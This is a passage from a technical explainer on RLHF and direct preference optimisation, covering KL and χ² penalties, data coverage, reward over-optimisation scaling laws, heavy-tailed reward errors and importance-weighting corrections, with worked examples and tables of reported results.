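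How well this protects users depends on λ. In the example with y₃, suppose the clipped reward model assigns y₁ a score of 0.5 and y₂ a score of −0.5. The model has no data on y₃ and happens to assign y₃ the maximum score of 1. RLHF produces y₃ 0.02 percent of the time at λ = 1, 3 percent at λ = 0.1, and 82 percent at λ = 0.05. With a weak enough penalty, RLHF therefore fails much as DPO can.

To test the value of fresh samples, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and estimated it from the current policy's own responses. They call the result hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). In the earlier example, this extra penalty would favour policy A over policy B, although their DPO losses are equal. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge:

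| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. When used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, HyPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 26.0 to 30.7 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for DPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

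These experiments isolate the effect of the KL penalty on fresh samples, but they don't compare DPO directly with RLHF. HyPO's win rate on summaries was also lower than published win rates for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, report that some earlier experiments found online reinforcement learning important for good results, while others found offline methods sufficient. The relative capacities of the reward model and the policy may partly explain this disagreement. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show theoretically that RLHF, DPO or online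 DPO can each perform best, and that these capacities affect the result even when optimisation is exact.

### How little a KL limit charges for rare responses

Even when training measures KL divergence correctly, it may barely restrain the policy. Suppose a response has a reference probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and a new policy gives it 10 percent of the time while scaling everything else down in proportion. The KL divergence is

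0.1 · log(0.1/e^(−10)) + 0.9 · log(0.9/(1 − e^(−10))) ≈ 0.67 nats.

A limit of log 2 would allow this, although the response is now about 2,200 times as likely as before. The χ² divergence is another measure of how far a policy has moved:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y).

For the same change, χ² is about 220. When μ = π_ref, χ² equals C(π) − 1, so it directly measures coverage. C(π) is therefore about 221, so the average reward error can be up to 15 times as large under the new policy as under the reference.

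The difference between KL and χ² divergence is larger for rarer responses. If the reference probability is e^(−20) instead of e^(−10), a policy that gives the response 10 percent of the time has a KL divergence of 1.67 nats, only 1 nat more, but its χ² divergence rises from 220 to nearly 5 million. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the possible reward error grows with the square root of C(π). The error can therefore grow exponentially while the KL divergence grows linearly.

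As C(π) grows, a χ² penalty eventually exceeds what a policy can gain from errors in the reward. Ignoring constants, that gain is at most √C(π) · e, and the penalty subtracts λ · C(π). The difference is largest when √C(π) = e/(2λ), where it equals e²/(4λ), or 0.05 if e is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. After the penalty is subtracted, a policy's score can exceed its true reward by at most this amount, however rare the responses it moves to.

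### χ²-preference optimisation

χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, applies this idea without training a separate reward model. DPO computes the implied reward of a response from log(π/π_ref). χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

in its place, and clips the difference between the two responses. The new term comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty remains because a χ² penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the implied reward can then no longer be read off from the policy.

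The extra term limits how quickly probabilities can grow with reward. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty allows a response's probability to increase by a factor of up to e^(R/λ), while χPO allows a factor of about 1 + R/λ. At R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these factors are 22,000 and 11. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with probability e^(−10), and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point higher than the usual response. At λ = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy produces that response half the time, while χPO produces it 0.04 percent of the time.

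Huang and colleagues use an example with four responses to show why a developer might want such caution. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 1/2 under the reference policy. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a bad response with a reward of 0 has the remaining probability. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the reward model has no data to show which is better.

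Suppose n is 1,000 and the guess is wrong. At λ = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the wrong rare response 96 percent of the time and averages a reward of 0.02, while χPO gives the safe response 99 percent of the time and averages almost 0.50. Increasing the KL weight to about 0.145 brings the KL-regularised policy within 0.03 of the safe response's reward, but χPO gets within 0.003. A more elaborate construction in the paper extends DPO's failure to every KL weight.

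The general guarantee is that, for any fixed policy π* and a λ suited to it, χPO's average reward falls short of π*'s by at most an amount proportional to √(C(π*)/n). This bound depends on the coverage of π* but not of other policies. In the example, the policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2, so χPO can compete with it using a modest dataset. No method can reliably find the best response, which has a coefficient of 2n.

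This approach is called pessimism because it treats uncertain responses as worse than they seem. It gives up rare responses that really are better, which reduces the expected reward by about λ · C(π*). The best λ balances this reduction against errors in the reward, but it depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that a single λ works well for all comparison policies, but they know of no way to find it from the data. A default λ that doesn't depend on C(π*) still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of C(π*).

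The guarantee's error bound includes a factor of e^(2R), so the number of comparisons needed for a given error includes a factor of e^(4R), which is about 100 million at R = 4.6. These factors arise because the logistic curve is flat at its ends, where choices reveal little about the size of a reward gap.

A more basic limit arises when no single reward explains people's choices. Huang and colleagues prove that data with good coverage of NLHF's target policy isn't always enough to find that policy. They construct two populations in which the target policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of these populations some rival beats the returned policy by an expected margin of at least 1/16. Ruling out such a rival also requires data on how the rivals perform. NLHF therefore needs broader data than a single-reward method needs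 when all users agree.

χPO also assumes that judges compare responses from π_ref. In the three-response distortion example, the reference gives b half the time, while b makes up 3 percent of what judges see. A policy that always gives b has a density ratio of 2 relative to π_ref but 33 relative to μ. A χ² penalty measured from π_ref would charge as little for b as for a, even though the data on both are sparse.

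In an experiment on the TL;DR dataset, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline:

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

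χPO does much better when the penalty is weak or training runs long. At the standard setting, with λ = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is well within the margin of error. The same λ also restrains χPO more strongly, because it multiplies an additional penalty. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO, and it covers only one task and one small model.

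### When a KL penalty reduces the data needed

A KL penalty can also reduce the number of comparisons needed for learning. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove that, with good coverage, a developer can get within ε of the optimal value of the penalised objective using on the order of 1/(λ·ε) comparisons. Earlier analyses gave a bound of order 1/ε², the same as without a penalty.

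The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes a small error in the reward change the policy's probabilities only slightly. Near the optimum, a slight change has almost no effect on the objective, so the loss is proportional to the squared error divided by λ. Without the penalty, the same error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another, and the loss can be proportional to the error itself.

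Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, their true reward gap is 1, and λ is 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.1 lowers the penalised objective by about 0.00095. Overestimating the gap by 0.05 lowers the objective by about 0.00024, a quarter as much. This loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n, so the loss does too.

The improvement matters only when ε is smaller than λ. At λ = 0.1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants, but there is no saving at λ = 0.01 or below. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two regimes, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

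Their algorithm uses two rounds of human feedback. In the first, judges compare responses from the reference policy, and the developer uses the results to train an intermediate policy. In the second, judges compare responses from the intermediate policy, and the developer fits the final reward to both sets of comparisons. The first round needs about D²/λ² comparisons, where D² is a coverage coefficient, and the second needs about 1/(λ·ε). Coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the two rounds need about 400 and 2,000 comparisons, leaving out constants and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If a coverage coefficient of 100 multiplied the second figure, the total would be 200,000.

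D² measures coverage through the reward model instead of the density ratio. It is the largest ratio, over all responses and pairs of candidate reward functions, of the pair's squared difference on one response to their average squared difference on responses from the reference policy. If the reward is linear in d features and the reference policy covers those features well, D² can be of order d, however many texts exist. A reward model can then learn about texts that no judge has seen, as in the earlier example with the linear feature.

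These results are compatible with the case for χPO. In the example with the safe response, the two candidate reward functions differ only on the rare responses, which the reference policy gives once in n attempts, so D² is about n. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the first round would need about 400,000 comparisons, far more than the 1,000 available. In addition, Huang and colleagues measure the reward itself, while Zhao and colleagues measure reward minus the KL penalty. A policy can be within ε of the best value of the penalised objective and still have a low reward when the penalty is too strong.

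Later work relaxes the coverage requirement for the penalised objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains order 1/ε from a fixed dataset that covers only a single policy, without explicit pessimism. The result holds for both Bradley–Terry choices and general preferences. The proof relies on the KL penalty keeping every possible optimum within a bounded density ratio of the reference. This explains how it can avoid the impossibility result for NLHF, which concerns an equilibrium without a penalty. But the ratio can be as large as e^(R/λ), so the guarantee may be weak at the small values of λ common in practice.

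Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage would not be enough for ordinary RLHF, because a policy within a KL limit can still have an exponentially large density ratio. Newer results suggest that it is enough when λ is fixed and ε is small. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) credits an earlier 2026 paper with showing that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for offline bandits, a simplified setting in which an algorithm learns from a fixed record of choices and rewards.

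Much of this work assumes that the reference policy produced the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) identifies several recent analyses that make this assumption, but its own analysis separates the data distribution μ from the reference policy π_ref. It requires μ to cover the KL-regularised optimum, which depends on π_ref and λ. A developer who reuses preference data from another model would need such coverage.

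## Reward over-optimisation and corrections for shifted data

Where coverage is poor, a learned reward contains large errors. Training favours responses with a high learned reward, so it tends to select those that the reward model overrates. This leads to over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as the learned reward rises. It can happen even if all users agree. Suppose everyone's liking for an answer rises steadily with length up to 200 words, then falls at the same rate. If judges only compared answers of 50 to 150 words, a reward model that extends the trend will score a 350-word answer far above a 200-word one, although users like the 350-word answer no better than a 50-word one.

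Distortion, in contrast, can persist however many comparisons judges make, because comparisons omit information about how people's utilities differ. The two problems can also occur together. In the three-response example, when RLHF moves from an even split between a and b to b alone, the learned reward rises slightly while average utility falls from 0.12 to 0.05.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the problem as a form of covariate shift, in which a model's inputs differ from those it was trained on. In RLHF, stronger optimisation increases the shift by moving the policy further from the responses that judges compared.

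### Experiments with a simulated judge

Because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

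They optimised policies in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d · (α − γ·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − γ·log d)

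The constants α and γ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

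Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A single gold model made every judgement, so disagreement between judges cannot explain the decline. The compared responses came from the policy before optimisation, so μ and π_ref matched at the start. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when the mismatch bound B is zero.

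Random noise in the reward cannot explain the decline either. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance. Each extra point of learned reward then brings 0.8 points of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" no longer hold.

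The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of DPO and similar methods by GPT-4 win rates. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

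### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one for a simplified setting. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has n comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL limit of τ. The expected gain over the reference policy is then at most

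σ · √(2 · min{τ, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The first quantity in the minimum reflects how rare excellent responses are. Responses at least σ√(2τ) above average make up very roughly a fraction e^(−τ) of a normal distribution, and a policy that gives only those responses has a KL divergence of about τ nats from the reference policy. The second quantity reflects the data, which compare at most 2n responses, about 2pn of them relevant to the prompt. The data don't distinguish the other responses from one another, so no policy can do better in expectation than the best of those 2pn.

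With p = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and raising the KL limit above 7.6 nats cannot increase that maximum. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.45σ. The paper therefore recommends increasing the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A construction in the paper achieves the same rate of growth, up to a constant factor, even with noisy choices. However, whenever any of the responses that judges compared are relevant, the construction's reference policy gives only those, so it has good coverage by design.

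The theorem predicts that the gain levels off, but not that it falls. The construction uses the expected true reward given the data, so a policy's average learned reward equals its average true reward in expectation, and further optimisation does no harm. True quality falls only if the reward model is overconfident about responses it has little data on.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score for each reward model. For the smallest model, a curve in √log n explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √n and 57.1 percent for n.

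A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Tests on the two larger models favoured √log n when the labels had no noise. The growth is clearly slow, but the evidence that it follows √log n exactly is weaker. The experiments did not use human judges or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit restrains the policy only if large reward errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x under the reference policy falls more slowly than any exponential in x. A policy can then achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

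To see why, choose a large error t and raise the total probability of responses with errors above t to c/t. Since each of these errors is at least t, they add at least c to the average learned reward. If P(t) is their probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/P(t)) grows in proportion to t, and the cost stays near c. For c = 10, the exact divergences are:

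| Error threshold t | New probability | Heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t² | Exponential tail, P(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999 percent of the time, so users hardly notice a difference. If true utility has a light tail, its average cannot rise much at such a small divergence, even though the learned reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

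The closed-form optimum also fails in this case because its constant Z is infinite for every λ, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Training may still not find the harmful policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

If the error has a light tail and is independent of utility, weakening the penalty helps users. Suppose utility and the error are normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances v and s. The KL-regularised optimum then raises average utility by v/λ and the average error by s/λ, so a smaller λ always increases average utility, though by less than it increases the reward model's average score. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that average utility grows without limit as λ approaches zero, if utility has no upper limit.

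Real errors are probably not independent of utility. In the answer-length example, the error grows as utility falls. Light tails therefore rule out large gains in learned reward when the KL divergence is close to zero, but ordinary over-optimisation can still occur at a larger divergence.

Other ways of selecting high rewards have the same weakness. Suppose a developer keeps only responses above a reward threshold, and the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and independent of utility. As the threshold rises, responses are eventually selected mostly for their error, and their average utility returns to that of the reference policy.

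Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. For 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards were roughly normal and showed no sign of a heavy tail. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards were also roughly normal, but the results for Starling were ambiguous.

Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found received a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the Llama model's own answers, but the Llama model assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing that text 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. These two models therefore don't appear vulnerable to catastrophic Goodhart,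 but a stronger search or another reward model could give a different result.

In theory, capping the reward for each response removes the danger. If no response can score more than 10 above the average, one that the policy gives 1 percent of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average reward. Capping only the average reward can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. The policy can reach that cap through rare, extreme responses, then improve its objective by moving closer to the reference policy, which returns its average utility to the starting level.

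Kwa and colleagues also suspect that a controller that holds KL divergence at a fixed target could lead to no true gain. At a constant divergence, the policy can raise its learned reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while lowering the quality of its other answers. Their argument for this is informal.

### Reward error and clipped KL estimates

When developers estimate the KL penalty from samples, they sometimes clip extreme log ratios to stabilise training, which changes the objective. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the gap between a policy's measured score and its true value by the sum of three errors. These come from testing a limited number of prompts and responses, clipping the log ratios, and using the learned reward on responses from a different distribution than its training data.

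Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is 0.05, and the developer clips log ratios at ±10. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, the sampling error is at most 0.044 with 95 percent confidence. If 1 percent of responses exceed the clipping threshold, by 20 on average, clipping adds an error of at most 0.01. By the earlier coverage bound, the learned reward adds at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error. If C(π) is 25 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, this bound is 0.5, far more than the other two combined.

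Evaluating more responses reduces only the sampling error. The clipping error remains unless the threshold rises, and reducing the reward error requires a better reward model or data closer to the policy. In this example, the paper's rule for balancing sampling error against clipping error would clip about 4.4 percent of the log ratios. The main text contains no experiments that test the bounds or this rule.

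The paper uses π_ref both for the KL reference and for the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the comparisons, so its analysis doesn't isolate the effect of a mismatch between μ and π_ref. However, the part of the bound about reward error depends only on where the comparisons came from, so a developer with mismatched data should measure C(π) relative to μ.

### Reweighting old comparisons

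If the shift from data to policy causes over-optimisation, correcting for it should help. One method is importance weighting, which makes a training example count more if it is more common under the new distribution than under the old one. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the reward model. They multiply each comparison's loss by

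[π(winner) / μ(winner)] · [π(loser) / μ(loser)],

where π is the current policy and μ is the initial model that produced the comparisons. If the policy gives both responses twice as often as before, their comparison counts four times as much.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that more comparisons of the initial model's responses can't replace this correction. When a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, ordinary training makes it most accurate on those responses. In a two-dimensional test problem with a very small reward network, ordinary PPO first improved the true reward and then made it worse. Retraining the network with importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

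Their language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the smaller reward model with importance weights and made the current policy the new KL reference. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained policy's answer higher than a reference answer from the dataset. PPO is the ordinary RLHF baseline for every model except the largest, which used GRPO. The column for fresh samples shows results for a method that draws new responses from the policy and labels them automatically.

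| Model and task | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Fresh samples, automatic labels | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | not tested | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
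| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The full method did best in every row, although only the first row averages several random seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano was used instead to label the data and judge the summaries, the win rate was 57.0 percent with PPO and 70.4 percent with three stages.

The importance weights probably contributed little to these gains. The probabilities of whole texts can change enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. If the policy has made both summaries in a pair about 150 times as likely, this reduces the pair's weight from about 22,000 to 1.01. Most comparisons must therefore have counted almost equally. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement.

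An ablation with one random seed suggests that most of the gain has another cause, the updated KL reference. PPO reached 59.6 percent, and PPO with the original reward model but an updated KL reference reached 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three.

That result is hard to explain by reward error alone. The gold score improved even though the reward model stayed the same and the new reference allowed the policy to move further from the comparisons. The fixed reference therefore limited ordinary PPO, at least in part. Lowering λ also improved PPO, but less than the full method did. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, resets its reference in the same way.

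*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar weights to DPO's loss. Near the start of training, this loss includes an approximate KL penalty, but the approximation works only while the data resemble the current policy's responses. The weights are meant to restore the penalty as the policy moves away from the data. They use π_ref as the denominator, assuming it produced the responses being compared, so they too shift the old data towards the current policy.

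Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on several datasets. With a gold reward model as the judge of summaries and λ = 0.01, ordinary DPO and most alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. Weighted DPO did not, and neither did χPO, which uses a χ² penalty. The results on chat tasks, at λ = 0.05, were more mixed:

| Method | HH win rate, reward model | HH win rate, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
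|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO on every measure, but χPO did best on AlpacaEval. Results can depend heavily on the judge, and even a gold reward model can be a poor measure of what people want. The reward model scored the length-corrected version above ordinary DPO, while GPT-4 rated it much lower.

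The weights can also weaken updates as training proceeds. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. If each becomes a tenth as likely as under the reference, their comparison gets a weight of 0.01 and almost stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues also capped large weights and got the best results with a cap of about 2.7, so the method could reduce a comparison's influence far more than increase it. Average weights fell during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping. Their results therefore don't establish that estimating the loss under the current policy is what prevents over-optimisation.

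### Correcting for the original mismatch

Both reweighting methods treat the initial policy as the source of the comparisons, so they correct for the policy's movement during training but not for a mismatch between μ and π_ref before training starts. To correct for that mismatch, a developer would weight each response by π_ref/μ.

In the three-response distortion example, a comparison between a and b would get a weight of about 278, and comparisons involving c would get almost none. The reward model would then rank a first, as it does with matched data. But judges rarely compare a with b, so the result would depend on very few judgements.

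Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each response under μ. Developers who use public data may not have access to the models that generated it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) studies this problem in theory, for cases where a single reward explains all choices.

A simpler option is to move the reference policy towards the data by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested this on a model that works with images and text, using preference data collected for a different family of models. Ordinary DPO learned slowly and had unstable gradients, which the paper attributes to the mismatch. DPO was more stable with the fine-tuned reference. This comparison gives more direct evidence about the original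 mismatch than either reweighting study, but the extra training also taught the model to imitate good answers, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to a closer match.

### Fresh and fixed preference data

Asking judges to compare the current policy's responses avoids extreme importance weights. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds of new data divide the total distance d equally, with the same α and γ in each round, the gain becomes

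d · (α − γ·log d + γ·log k).

At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, two rounds would increase that gain by 69 percent and four rounds by 139 percent. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula fails at very short distances.

New responses also need reliable labels, because matching the distribution of responses doesn't guarantee a better reward if the labels contain errors. Ackermann and colleagues found that sampling from the current policy and labelling the responses automatically gave worse results than PPO in three of four comparisons. They found no public code for this method and wrote their own version, which may have affected its performance.

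Nguyen and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which Tang and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training. Both over-optimised, but offline training lost more quality at a given KL divergence. Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. This is evidence that better coverage doesn't account for the whole advantage of online training.

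The amount of data also affects which approach works best. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO and a weighted variant did better than methods that sample from the policy when there were fewer comparisons, but worse when there were more. A poor reward model may therefore cancel the benefit of training on fresh responses.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that comparisons from the current policy can expose ranking errors that fixed data hide. They still can't teach the model much about good answers that it never produces. Stronger models can provide examples of such answers, but using them also moves μ away from π_ref. To measure how much harm that mismatch does, an experiment would have to change only the source of the compared responses, keeping the judges, the number of comparisons, the reference policy and the KL limit the same. The reweighting experiments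 instead change the loss or the reference and leave the source of the responses unchanged.
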